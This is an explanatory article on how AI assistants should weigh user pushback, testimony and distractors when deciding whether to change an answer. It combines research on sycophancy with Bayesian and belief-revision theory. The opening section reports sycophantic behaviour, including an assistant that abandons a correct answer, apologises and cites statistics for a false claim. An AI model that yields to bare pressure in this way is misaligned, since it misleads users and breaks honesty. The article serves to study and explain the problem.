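# When an AI Should Change Its Answer: Telling Evidence from Pressure and Distraction

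## What can new context contain, and what are the two ways of responding badly?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that generate text. Conversations usually continue after an assistant's first answer. Users object, paste in documents, quote other people or drift off the subject, and software tools return search results and calculations. All of this becomes part of the model's *context*, the text it receives when it answers. Only some of this text is a good reason to change an answer. Researchers study what distinguishes good reasons from the rest, whether current models can tell the difference, and how developers could train them to do it better.

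*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user asks which country produced the most rice in 2020, and the assistant correctly answers China. We can extend the example with five messages the user might send next.

- "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" This is *pressure*: disagreement or insistence that offers no new reason about the question.
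- A table from a statistical yearbook that ranks countries by the rice they harvested in 2020. This is evidence about the question itself, whichever country heads the table.
- "A professor of agricultural economics told me it was India." This is testimony, and its weight depends on the professor's *reliability*, the probability that a source's statement on a question of this kind is correct.
- "I had rice for lunch at an Indian restaurant." This is a *distractor*, material with no bearing on the question, even though it happens to bring up a rival answer.
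- "Sorry, I meant the largest exporter." This replaces the question. The answer is now India, and an assistant that gives it has not gone back on anything.

In the original example, the user sent the first message. The assistant apologised for its error, named India, and cited United Nations food statistics to support the false claim.

Real messages often combine several kinds of context. A user may insist on an answer, mention a medical degree and attach a journal article, all in the same message. Experimenters separate these by holding the claim fixed and changing what surrounds it. For instance, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) attributes the same answer to the user, to a professor who teaches the subject, or to a standard textbook. Such studies call a bare "I believe the answer is B" a *cue*, meaning text that points to one answer without giving valid evidence for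 it.

### Memory, context and labels

Developers build an assistant in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text rather than following instructions, as the guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate target responses, which teaches it to answer requests but not which of two answers is better. Preference training teaches it which is better. People, or other models standing in for them, compare pairs of responses, and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate preference model learns from these comparisons to score responses, and the assistant learns to produce responses that score well.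 Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant on the pairs directly, without a separate scorer.

Training leaves knowledge in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Those numbers normally stay fixed during a conversation, so information that is newer or specific to the conversation has to come from the context. The two sources usually agree, but they can conflict. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) reports tests in which Isabelle Augenstein's research group asked models about fixed, changing and disputed facts and supplied passages that contradicted what the models had learned. The altered passages had more effect on answers about facts that never change. A sensible policy would be the reverse, giving way more readily on facts that change, such as who holds an office. Augenstein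 also identifies the question of when context *should* override memory as a gap in the research.

The format of the context does little to help a model tell evidence from pressure or distraction. A chat system joins everything into one long sequence, with markers that show which parts came from the developer, the user, a tool or the assistant itself. Developers train models to rank instructions by these roles, but the markers don't show whether the text is true, whether it bears on the question, or whether its author knows the subject. A user's message can contain a textbook page or a bluff. Models also have trouble separating instructions from the material they are meant to work on. According to *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes a new model architecture, ordinary models encode both in the same way, and in earlier tests no model separated them reliably.

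So a model has to judge from the content how much weight a passage deserves, and labels can interfere with that judgment. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. They then repeated the same text under another label. On 30 arithmetic problems, Llama-3.3-70B never flagged the error when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but flagged it 87% of the time when the same text also appeared as a stored memory. The models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the mistake, so the label mainly affected whether they explicitly rejected the claim.

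Text that makes no claim about the answer can also influence a model. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) placed a single sentence before multiple-choice questions and measured how far it shifted the model's probabilities. "One of the listed options is B" produced between half and all of the shift that came from a professor's statement that the answer *is* B. The remark about lunch could therefore plausibly have an effect too.

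### Yielding too easily and holding too long

To describe these responses properly, we need *credence*, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers commonly measure a model's credence by the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. For example, an assistant might assign 0.8 to China and 0.15 to India. A new message can change those numbers substantially without changing which country comes first, so a model can respond well or badly even when its answer stays the same.

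A change is *warranted* if the support available at the time justifies it. How much a message supports a claim depends on its likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the message would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. An assistant can make two errors. *Unwarranted yielding* is changing an answer without sufficient reason, as when the assistant drops China because the user asked whether it was sure. *Unwarranted holding* is keeping an answer, or one's confidence in it, when new information justifies a change. The assistant would have made this error if it had first answered India, the user had pasted in the yearbook table with China at the top, and it had repeated India.

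An assistant can avoid both errors and still be wrong, or make one of them and be right. If a reputable yearbook put India first because of a misprint, an assistant that followed it might be reasonable but mistaken. If an assistant changed its answer from India to China merely because the user sounded annoyed, it would be right only by luck.

The obvious cure for yielding is to make the model firmer in general, and the trouble with this shows up in a little arithmetic. Yao and colleagues define a model's *gap* as its lead for its own answer over a rival, in log-probability:

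gap = log p(own answer) − log p(rival answer)

The *push* of a message is the amount by which it shrinks that lead. The model can switch to the rival only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unsupported opinion has a push of 1.5 and the yearbook table has a push of 4. If the assistant starts with China by a lead of 1, the opinion alone makes it switch. Training that adds 4 to every lead prevents this, but when the assistant starts with India by a lead of 1, its lead is now 5 and the table can't correct the answer either. Adding only 2 would block the opinion and still let the table correct the answer, but not on a question where the mistaken lead began at 2.5, since it would rise to 4.5. A uniform increase works only where good and bad reasons differ in push by more than the leads differ from question to question. Making the model more open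 in general has a similar problem, because a lead small enough for the table to overcome may also be small enough for the opinion to overcome.

Yao and colleagues found that post-training multiplied models' leads by a factor of roughly two to twenty, depending on the model family and the dataset, while accuracy mostly moved by only a few points. The models with larger leads changed their answers less often when a suggestion accompanied the question. This was because the suggestion had a larger lead to overcome, not because the models had started to discount it. A large lead therefore makes a model less likely to abandon its answer whether that answer is right or wrong.

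The same model can be both too attached to its own answer and too easily swayed by contradiction. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a town. They then told the models what a second, fictitious model had chosen and how accurate it was, and asked for a final answer. Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible, although seeing the answer again adds almost no information about the latitude. Yet it also gave opposing advice much more weight than agreeing advice, in a way that departs from what probability theory prescribes. Earlier work described in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) located a one-dimensional "knob" inside models that shifts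 them between following the context and following memory, but no single setting of it would correct both errors.

### Sycophancy and its disputed origin

Most research on yielding calls it *sycophancy*, a model's excessive accommodation of what the user believes or wants to hear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance, because agreeing with a valid claim is just good assistance.

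Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for different things. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. The papers apply the term to giving up a correct fact, echoing a political opinion, praising poor work and softening unwelcome feedback, among other behaviours. Nearly all the experts (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but individual experts disagreed widely about which behaviours qualify. The behaviour they rated most sycophantic was moving from a correct to an incorrect position after a user pushes back. One benchmark ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested and another ranks it as the least, because they measure different behaviours. Unwarranted yielding only partly overlaps with sycophancy, since a model can adopt a wrong answer from a mistaken search result without trying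 to please anyone, and it can flatter a user without changing its answer.

The long-standing explanation for the behaviour is human preferences, and 88.7% of the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed agreed that RLHF or preference learning is the primary cause. Much of the evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, who took 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset of human comparisons, had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, and fitted a statistical model to predict which response people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but the effect was modest. No feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

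*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how training could enlarge such a tilt. Let *A* be 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it does not, let *r* be the reward for the response, and let β be the strength of the optimization. For small β, the rate of endorsement changes by approximately β · Cov(*A*, *r*), with the covariance taken over the responses the model would have given before this training. Endorsement therefore rises when endorsing responses receive a higher average reward than correcting ones, so the bias that optimization amplifies has to come from the reward. The effect nearly vanishes when the earlier model almost always endorses the belief or almost never does, because *A* then barely varies.

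*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) disputes that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. It tested three open models at every major stage of training, on three benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. This is good evidence about those three models, but weaker evidence about the large commercial assistants, whose intermediate training stages outsiders cannot inspect. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that preference training may have contributed indirectly, because larger models that had gone through it wrote a sizable portion of the fine-tuning data.

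The preference data are also inconclusive. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that in three datasets, people's preferred responses were more agreeable than the alternatives by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margins were often largest where the user was right. A model trained on such data could still wrongly learn that agreement itself earns reward. The margin was also larger in some cases, such as invalid moral and interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses and the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points.

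Part of the disagreement probably comes from treating two behaviours as one. Yao and colleagues compared 13 saved versions of models from different stages of training. Every base model showed deference to a claim placed alongside the question, and the base models already gave a professor more weight than an unreliable stranger. But when a bare objection followed an answer they had already given, the base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers, while every later version, starting with supervised fine-tuning, abandoned them more often.

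Results for base models also depend heavily on how experimenters ask the question. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that four of five base models followed misleading cues no more than 4% as often as their assistant versions. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) used the same prompt format for both versions and only questions that both had answered correctly without the cue. It found that base models gave in significantly *more* often than their assistant versions in four of six families. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 81% for the base model and 58% for the assistant. In a chat format, several of the base models rarely answered correctly to begin with, so a low count of changed answers there is weak evidence of resistance. If Yao and colleagues are right, better preference data alone would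 not remove most of the deference to claims in the prompt, and would come too late to prevent the capitulation that appears during supervised fine-tuning.

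## When does new information count as evidence?

Information is evidence about a claim if its probability depends on whether the claim is true. Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that asks how degrees of belief should respond to what a person learns, builds its account of relevance on this idea. Let H be the claim, E the new information, and P(E | H) the probability of E if H is true. Then:

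E bears on H if and only if P(E | H) ≠ P(E | not-H)

If E is more probable when H is true, it supports H. If E is less probable when H is true, it counts against H, and if the two probabilities are equal, E is irrelevant to H. As James Joyce explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), this test always agrees with another one, which asks whether learning E would change a person's credence in H. (Both tests assume that the person is not already certain about H or E.)

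Whether information supports a claim depends on both P(E | H) and P(E | not H), though the second is easy to forget. Information that fits a claim perfectly is worthless as evidence if it fits the claim's denial just as well.

### Odds and weight of evidence

Suppose an assistant has quoted a figure for China's 2020 rice harvest from a statistical yearbook and is 90% confident that the figure is right. It then opens the publisher's list of corrections. There is an 80% chance of finding a correction note beside the figure if it is wrong, and a 4% chance if it is right, because publishers occasionally mark the wrong line. These numbers are invented, but they are enough to work out what the assistant should believe.

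The calculation is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.9 means odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1. Bayes' rule in odds form is:

odds of H after learning E = odds of H before × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. For the note it is 0.04/0.8, or 1/20, so the odds fall from 9 to 9/20, a credence of about 0.31. If the assistant finds no note, the ratio is 0.96/0.2, or 4.8, so the odds rise to 43.2, a credence of about 0.98.

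The likelihood ratio gives a credence only when combined with a prior probability. Only 4% of correct figures get a note, but that doesn't mean a figure with a note has a 4% chance of being right. Its chance also depends on how probable it was to begin with. Statisticians call ignoring this the base-rate fallacy.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. In *Weight of Evidence*, I. J. Good (1985) defines the weight of a piece of evidence as the logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies the odds. Adding this weight to the initial log-odds gives the final log-odds. Good learned the method from Alan Turing while breaking codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. Turing measured weight in *decibans*, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor. Good thought one deciban was about the smallest difference in evidence that people could notice. In the example,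 the assistant starts at 9.5 decibans in favour of the figure, and the note subtracts 13, leaving it at −3.5.

| What the assistant finds | Probability if the figure is right | Probability if it is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Weight in decibans | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A note | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.05 | −13.0 | 0.31 |
| No note | 0.96 | 0.2 | 4.8 | +6.8 | 0.98 |

The gap that Yao and colleagues measured in language models is also on this scale, since it is the log-odds of one answer against one rival. If a model followed Bayes' rule, the push of a message would equal its weight of evidence for the rival, so the push would depend only on the two likelihoods and not on the size of the model's lead.

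### Why nobody can expect to be persuaded in a particular direction

Before the assistant opens the list, it can work out how likely it is to find a note. The probability is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.116. It therefore has an 11.6% chance of ending at 0.31 and an 88.4% chance of ending at 0.98, and the average of these, before rounding, is exactly 0.9. This holds for any evidence and any prior credence, because the rules of probability guarantee that

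P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E)

Eliezer Yudkowsky named this result in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). The assistant can be fairly confident that its credence will rise, but the likely rise is small (0.08) and the unlikely fall is large (0.59). Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel. If the assistant expected to be less confident on average after looking, it would already have reason to be less confident now.

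Yudkowsky illustrates a violation with the witch trials described in 1631 by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned women. Accusers treated a woman's fear in prison as proof of her guilt, but they also treated calm as proof, because witches were said to put on a bold front. They could have predicted that they would become more certain whatever she did, so her behaviour gave them no evidence. An assistant makes the same kind of mistake if it loses confidence whenever a user asks "Are you sure?" but gains none when the user doesn't ask.

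The guarantee covers only the agent's own expectations. Someone who knows that the figure is wrong should expect the assistant's credence to fall to 0.44 on average, and someone who knows that it is right should expect a rise to 0.95. So looking at the evidence is worthwhile, because the assistant can expect to move towards the truth even though it can't predict which direction that is. Turing pointed out to Good in 1941 that the expected weight of evidence in favour of the truth is never negative. In the example, it is about 6 decibans if the figure is right and 9 if it is wrong.

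### Background knowledge, copies and total evidence

The likelihoods of 0.04 and 0.8 depend on what else the assistant knows. Suppose it learns that the publisher put the same note beside every line of the table after changing the units. The note would then have appeared whether the figure was right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the credence should stay at 0.9. Background knowledge can also turn a distractor into evidence. The earlier remark about lunch at an Indian restaurant would be evidence for India if the user had promised beforehand to eat at a restaurant from whichever country topped the table. So the wording of a sentence isn't enough to tell whether it is relevant. For the same reason, Joyce treats "E is evidence for H" as shorthand for a statement about E, H and a particular person's background opinions.

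One fact can also make another irrelevant. Suppose a news site reports that the publisher has corrected the figure. If the assistant has not seen the list, the report is evidence. If it has already read the note, and the reporter had nothing else to go on, the report adds nothing. In the language of probability, the note *screens off* the report from the figure:

P(report | H, note) = P(report | not-H, note)

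This is why two reports copied from one source should not count twice. Suppose each news site would publish a report with probability 0.5 if the note existed and 0.01 if it did not, and that each relies only on the publisher's list. An assistant that has not seen the list and reads one report should multiply its odds by about 1/13.6, which lowers its credence to 0.40. A second report makes it surer that the note exists, so the combined factor becomes 1/19.8 and the credence 0.31. Further reports make almost no difference, because together they can't be stronger evidence than the note itself, which has a factor of 1/20. An assistant that treated two reports as two separate notes would multiply its odds by 1/400 and lower its credence to 0.02.

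Good explains that weights of evidence can simply be added only if the items are independent both when H is true and when it is false. Notes from two auditors who had checked the harvest data separately might meet this condition. If they did, and each auditor was as accurate as the publisher, the credence would drop to 0.02. When the items are not independent, the weight of the second has to be calculated given the first.

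Bayes' rule also gives the wrong result if an agent leaves out part of what it has learned. Good traces the requirement to use all the available evidence to John Locke, and its name, the principle of total evidence, to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1947). How a piece of information was selected is part of the evidence. Suppose a user searches twenty independent lists of corrections, each as accurate as the publisher's, and will forward a note if any list contains one. The chance that at least one list contains a note is 0.56 if the figure is right and almost 1 if it is wrong. An assistant that receives one note and knows about the search should lower its credence only to 0.83. If it knew only that the note existed, it should lower its credence to 0.31.

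### When the information is itself uncertain

So far the assistant has been certain about what it found. Real documents can be harder to read. Suppose the list of corrections is a blurred scan, and after studying it the assistant has a credence of 0.7 that the note belongs to its line. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. If the experience directly changes the credence in E to *q*, the new credence in H is:

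new P(H) = *q* × P(H | E) + (1 − *q*) × P(H | not-E)

For the scan, this gives 0.7 × 0.31 + 0.3 × 0.98, or about 0.51. If the scan were perfectly clear, *q* would be 1 and the rule would give the same result as before. If the scan were illegible, *q* would stay at 0.116 and the credence in the figure would stay at 0.9.

Jeffrey's rule assumes that the experience affects H only through E, and that P(H | E) and P(H | not-E) stay the same. Hanti Lin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, describes a case by Jonathan Weisberg where this causes a problem. Someone looks at a jelly bean, and its reddish appearance raises their credence that it is red. If they then learned that the lighting was deceptive, their credence should fall. But before they looked, the lighting had no bearing on the bean's colour, so deceptive lighting was equally probable whether or not the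 bean was red. Jeffrey's rule keeps those two conditional probabilities fixed, so they are still equal afterwards, and learning about the lighting can't lower the person's credence that the bean is red.

One way around this is to record the appearance ("it looked red") as well as the conclusion. Similarly, the assistant with the blurred scan would need to remember that its 0.7 came from a poor image, so that it could reconsider if it learned the image belonged to another edition.

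### Revising beliefs without probabilities

Sven Ove Hansson's *Logic of Belief Revision* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) surveys a second theory, which doesn't use numerical credences. The theory's standard version is the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, which includes everything that follows logically from them. To revise K by a new sentence *p*, the agent first gives up enough beliefs that K no longer implies not-*p*, and then adds *p* and its consequences. The resulting set is written K \* *p*.

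Suppose the assistant believes that the yearbook figure is right and that the publisher puts notes only beside wrong figures. It then learns that this figure has a note. It can't consistently hold all three beliefs, so if it accepts that the note is there, it has to give up one of the other two. Gärdenfors proposed that beliefs differ in *entrenchment*, meaning roughly how useful they are in inquiry, and that an agent should give up the least entrenched first. The belief about the publisher's practice supports many other conclusions, so the assistant would probably give up the belief about the single figure.

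The AGM model has a rule called the *success postulate*, which requires K \* *p* to contain *p*. The agent therefore accepts every input, however implausible. If the input is the sentence "the figure is wrong", the agent comes to believe it. The model specifies how to adjust existing beliefs to fit a new one, but not how to decide whether to accept it. Hansson calls the success postulate the most controversial of the six basic postulates for revision.

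The basic postulates also do little to protect unrelated beliefs. If a new sentence contradicts what an agent believes, they allow the agent to discard all its previous beliefs and keep only the new sentence and its consequences. Later researchers added conditions that limit the change to beliefs connected with the new sentence.

*Credibility-limited revision*, which Hansson and colleagues studied in 2001, adds a test for whether to accept new information. If the new sentence belongs to a set of credible sentences, the agent revises its beliefs as usual. Otherwise, its beliefs stay the same. Makinson's *screened revision* (1997) is similar, but rejects an input that contradicts a protected core of beliefs. In *selective revision*, the agent can accept part of an input. For example, it might accept a long message's claim that the publisher has issued corrections, but not its claim that they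 prove a conspiracy.

Bayesian updating has its own version of the success postulate, because an agent that updates on E becomes certain of E. The likeness is partly historical. According to Lin's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology* (2022), belief revision theory adopted axioms that William Harper and Isaac Levi first devised for changes in a Bayesian agent's certainties. A Bayesian agent can avoid being gullible by describing its evidence carefully. When a user writes "the figure is wrong", the assistant can be certain that the user wrote those words without being certain that they are true. Their likelihood ratio, which depends mainly on the user's reliability, then determines how much they count.

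An advantage of this graded treatment over simply accepting or rejecting each message is that evidence can add up. Suppose two independent messages each carry 6 decibans of evidence against the figure, and neither is credible enough to be in C. Credibility-limited revision rejects both and keeps no record of either. In the Bayesian calculation, the assistant's confidence in the figure falls from 9.5 decibans to 3.5 after the first message and to −2.5 after the second, so it should now think the figure is probably wrong. Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez (2008) proposed a remedy within belief revision, in which an input can make a sentence more plausible without yet making it a belief, so that the agent accepts it more easily later.

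Belief revision theory also separates learning more about a fixed situation from learning that the situation has changed. In Hansson's example, an agent knows that either a book or a magazine is on a table, but not both. If someone says that there is a book on the table, the agent should conclude that there is no magazine. If someone says that a book *has since been put* on the table, the agent should not conclude this, because the magazine may still be there. A user who says "the minister resigned this morning" likewise gives the assistant a reason to change its answer, but not to think that the old answer was wrong when it was given.

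### Where the numbers come from

Applying Bayes' rule requires a likelihood ratio, which the rule doesn't supply. The result can depend heavily on how that ratio is estimated. If the probability of a note on a correct figure were 0.2 instead of 0.04, seeing a note would lower the credence only to 0.69. If it were 0.01, the credence would fall to 0.10. Joyce lists three situations in which people can agree on a likelihood: they know the objective chance of the evidence, they know how often such evidence appears when the claim is true, or the claim logically implies the evidence. An assistant reading a publisher's corrections might have frequencies to use, but for most messages it has to estimate. Good suggests judging the ratio directly, because in many real cases both probabilities are tiny and hard to judge separately.

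Calculation and argument raise another difficulty because they can justify a change in confidence without new observations. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity implied a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years, and he rightly became more confident in the theory. According to Lin, Bayesians usually reply that Einstein learned something new, the logical fact that the theory implied the old data. But the standard rules of probability require an agent to be certain of every logical truth from the start, which would leave Einstein nothing to learn. The same problem arises when an assistant changes its answer after rechecking its arithmetic.

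### Do the rules of probability require updating?

The rules of probability govern how credences should fit together at one time. Before the assistant opens the list, its credence in the figure *given* a note is 0.31. The rules don't require its credence to become 0.31 after it sees a note. If it stays at 0.9, its new credences can still be consistent with one another. The philosopher Ian Hacking made this objection in 1967.

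The best-known argument for the rules of probability doesn't extend to updating in any obvious way. It uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. For example, someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial would pay $75 and $30 for two bets, exactly one of which will pay $100, and so would lose $5 whatever happened. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* credits Hacking with first noticing that an agent whose new credences obey the rules of probability avoids such a guaranteed loss, however it arrived at them.

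David Lewis replied with an argument about bets placed at different times. Suppose the assistant plans to stay at 0.9 even if it finds a note, and a bookmaker knows this.

1. Before the list is opened, the assistant sells a bet that pays $100 if the figure is right, with the sale cancelled if there is no note. Its fair price is $31.03.
2. It also buys, for $6.84, a bet that pays $58.97 if there is a note.
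3. If there is a note, it buys back the first bet for $90, which it now regards as fair.

The assistant loses $6.84 whether or not there is a note. If there is one, it loses $58.97 on the resale and wins that back on the second bet, but the second bet cost $6.84. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) recounts Lewis's proof that, in certain natural situations, an agent following any rule other than Bayesian updating is vulnerable to such a series of bets.

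Philosophers still dispute what this proves. The same kind of argument seems to show that people should always trust their own future opinions, including opinions they expect to hold when drunk. J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import* (2019) that the theorems also need assumptions about which evidence might arrive. The bookmaker in the example relies on the assistant finding out for certain whether there is a note. According to Lin, the main arguments support only *planning* to update by Bayes' rule and leave open whether an agent must carry out the plan when the evidence comes. That weakness matters less for an AI system than for a person, since developers who train an assistant choose in advance how it will respond.

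### Reasonable disagreement about the starting point

Agents that follow Bayes' rule can still disagree about whether to change an answer if they start with different credences. An assistant that began with a credence of 0.5 in the yearbook figure should drop to 0.05 after seeing the note. One that began at 0.99 should drop only to 0.83, and is right to keep its answer. No evidence could change a credence of exactly 1.

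Bayesians disagree about which of these starting points, or *priors*, are reasonable. Subjective Bayesians allow any prior that obeys the rules of probability. Objective Bayesians add that a prior should be free from bias, and many favour the principle of indifference, which spreads credence evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to. The principle has long been controversial, partly because the result depends on how one divides the possibilities. With two possibilities, "right" and "wrong", the figure gets a credence of 0.5, but if the possibilities are a thousand different harvests, it gets 0.001. Bayesians also disagree about whether each body of evidence permits only one set of credences, even if nobody can say what it is.

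More evidence often narrows these differences. After two independent notes, even the assistant that began at 0.99 should be down to 0.20. But a conversation may supply only one or two pieces of evidence, so the prior can easily decide the outcome. Because of this dependence, the statistician Richard Royall left priors out of the measurement of evidence and reported only likelihood ratios, as Joyce describes. A likelihood ratio alone doesn't determine which answer to give. But people who disagree about the prior can still agree that the note should move any assistant by 13 decibans, if they accept 0.04 and 0.8 as the likelihoods.

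## How much should an objection, an opinion or an argument count?

A user who writes "I don't think that's right" has given no reason, but the message can still be evidence that the answer is wrong. Suppose an assistant's answer has a 0.8 chance of being right, and users challenge 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. A challenge is then three times as likely when the answer is wrong, so it cuts the odds that the answer is right from 4 to 4/3, a probability of about 0.57. The answer is still more likely right than wrong, so the assistant should keep it but express less confidence. If the user moves on without objecting, the probability should rise slightly, to 0.84.

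How much a challenge should count depends on how much more often the user challenges wrong answers than right ones. If a user asks "Are you sure?" after every answer, the question is no evidence of a mistake. If an examiner challenges 30% of wrong answers but only 1% of right ones, one challenge should lower the AI's credence in its answer from 0.8 to 0.12.

How the assistant should respond to a challenge also depends on how confident it was and how many answers are possible. If its credence was 0.7, a challenge from the ordinary users lowers it to 0.44. If there are only two possible answers, the assistant should switch. If there are four, and the remaining credence is spread evenly over the other three, each of those has only 0.19, so the assistant should say that its original answer is probably wrong but still the best available.

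Researchers often use a simpler standard. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, count any change of answer after social pressure alone as a mistake. This is a sensible approximation when challenges carry almost no information or the assistant has good reason to be confident. It would be a poor standard for changes in confidence, because a challenge should usually shift the assistant's confidence a little.

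### Why repeating an objection adds so little

Suppose the user writes "I don't think that's right" a second time. The first message already showed that the user doubted the answer. If 60% of doubting users repeat themselves, whether or not the answer is right, the second message has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the credence should stay at 0.57. In the terms of the previous section, the user's doubt screens off the repetition. Dividing the odds by three again would wrongly lower the credence to 0.31, and doing the same for a third message would lower it to 0.13.

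A repeated objection may carry a little information if the assistant has explained its answer in between, since users with good grounds for doubt could be harder to satisfy. If 60% of users who were right to object persist after the explanation, compared with 50% of those who were wrong, the assistant's credence in its answer falls from 0.57 to 0.53 when a user persists. However, an objection from a second user who reached their doubts separately does justify dividing the odds by three again. The assistant should therefore count the number of independent objectors rather than the number of messages.

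### Opinions when there are two possible answers

A user who names a rival answer is giving testimony. The simplest case has two possible answers, A and B. The assistant favours A with credence *p*, and a source with reliability *r* says B. If B is correct, the source says so with probability *r*. If A is correct, the source says B only by mistake, with probability 1 − *r*. Bayes' rule then gives:

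odds of A afterwards = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*)/*r*

The assistant should switch if these odds are below 1, which happens when *p*(1 − *r*) is less than *r*(1 − *p*). Multiplying out the brackets puts −*pr* on both sides. It cancels and leaves a short rule:

switch if and only if *r* > *p*

If a source with a reliability of 0.75 says B, an assistant whose credence in A was 0.7 should change its answer, because its credence falls to 0.44, while one that started at 0.8 should keep its answer, because its credence falls only to 0.57. These results match those for the bare challenge above, because both messages divide the odds of A by three. A source with *r* = 0.5 is no more accurate than a coin flip, so its opinion should have no effect. If a source is usually wrong, its saying B is evidence for A.

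Yang and Yeung built a benchmark on this rule, described in a later section. To apply the rule, an assistant has to estimate its confidence in its answer and the source's credibility separately, as *Wavering Oracles* (2026) recommends. A source's stated reliability isn't enough to decide whether to change an answer. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models wrong suggestions from sources described as right 90% of the time, and acknowledges that the description was potential evidence from a model's point of view. A model could therefore have been reasonable to follow such a source, even though the suggestion was wrong.

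The calculation above assumes that the source's mistakes are independent of the assistant's. Without that assumption, the rule about switching still holds, because the party that is right more often overall is also right more often when the two disagree. The final credence changes, however. For example, if the assistant is right on 80% of a large set of similar two-answer questions, the source on 75%, and both on 70%, then the assistant alone is right on 10% and the source alone on 5%. The assistant is therefore right in about 67% of their disagreements, compared with 57% if their mistakes were independent.

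Both numbers have to apply to questions like the one in dispute. A user who is right about most everyday matters may be much less reliable about tax law. The assistant's credence also has to match its record. If it reports 0.9 on questions it gets right only 70% of the time, it will keep its answer when a source that is right 80% of the time disagrees, even though the source is more reliable.

### Opinions when there are more than two

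With four options, a source that is right half the time is far better than chance. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, work out this case for a source that names the correct option with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If B is correct, the source says B with probability *r*. If another option is correct, it says B with probability (1 − *r*)/3. Its statement therefore multiplies the odds of B by

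3*r*/(1 − *r*)

This factor is 1 when *r* is 0.25, the reliability of a random guess, and 3 when *r* is 0.5. With *K* options, *K* − 1 replaces the 3. (The two small models that Guo and colleagues tested this way moved towards the suggestion even when the prompt put the source's accuracy at 25%.)

Comparing *r* with *p* can now give the wrong result in either direction. Suppose the assistant's credences are 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B, and 0.05 each for C and D.

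- A source with *r* = 0.5 names B. The factor of 3 raises B's weight from 0.3 to 0.9, against 0.6 for A. Once the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, B has 0.56 and A has 0.38. The assistant should switch, although *r* is less than *p*.
- A source with *r* = 0.7 names C. The factor is 7, which raises C's weight to 0.35, still well below A's 0.6. The assistant should keep A, although *r* is greater than *p*.

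The assistant needs to multiply its credence in the suggested option by the factor, then compare the result with its credence in A. This is the same as the simple rule when the assistant considers all the rivals equally likely.

A specific suggestion can be strong evidence on an open-ended question, because there are many possible wrong answers and a source is unlikely to give any particular one by chance. But people's mistakes tend to cluster. Someone who is wrong about the largest rice producer is more likely to say India than Iceland. If a source with *r* = 0.5 names India in 90% of its mistakes, its answer of "India" multiplies the odds that India is correct by only 0.5/0.45, or about 1.1.

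### When the user knows more

Users are far more reliable than an assistant about some subjects, such as where they live, what they ate and what is in their contract. The assistant has little information of its own about these, so it should usually accept what users tell it.

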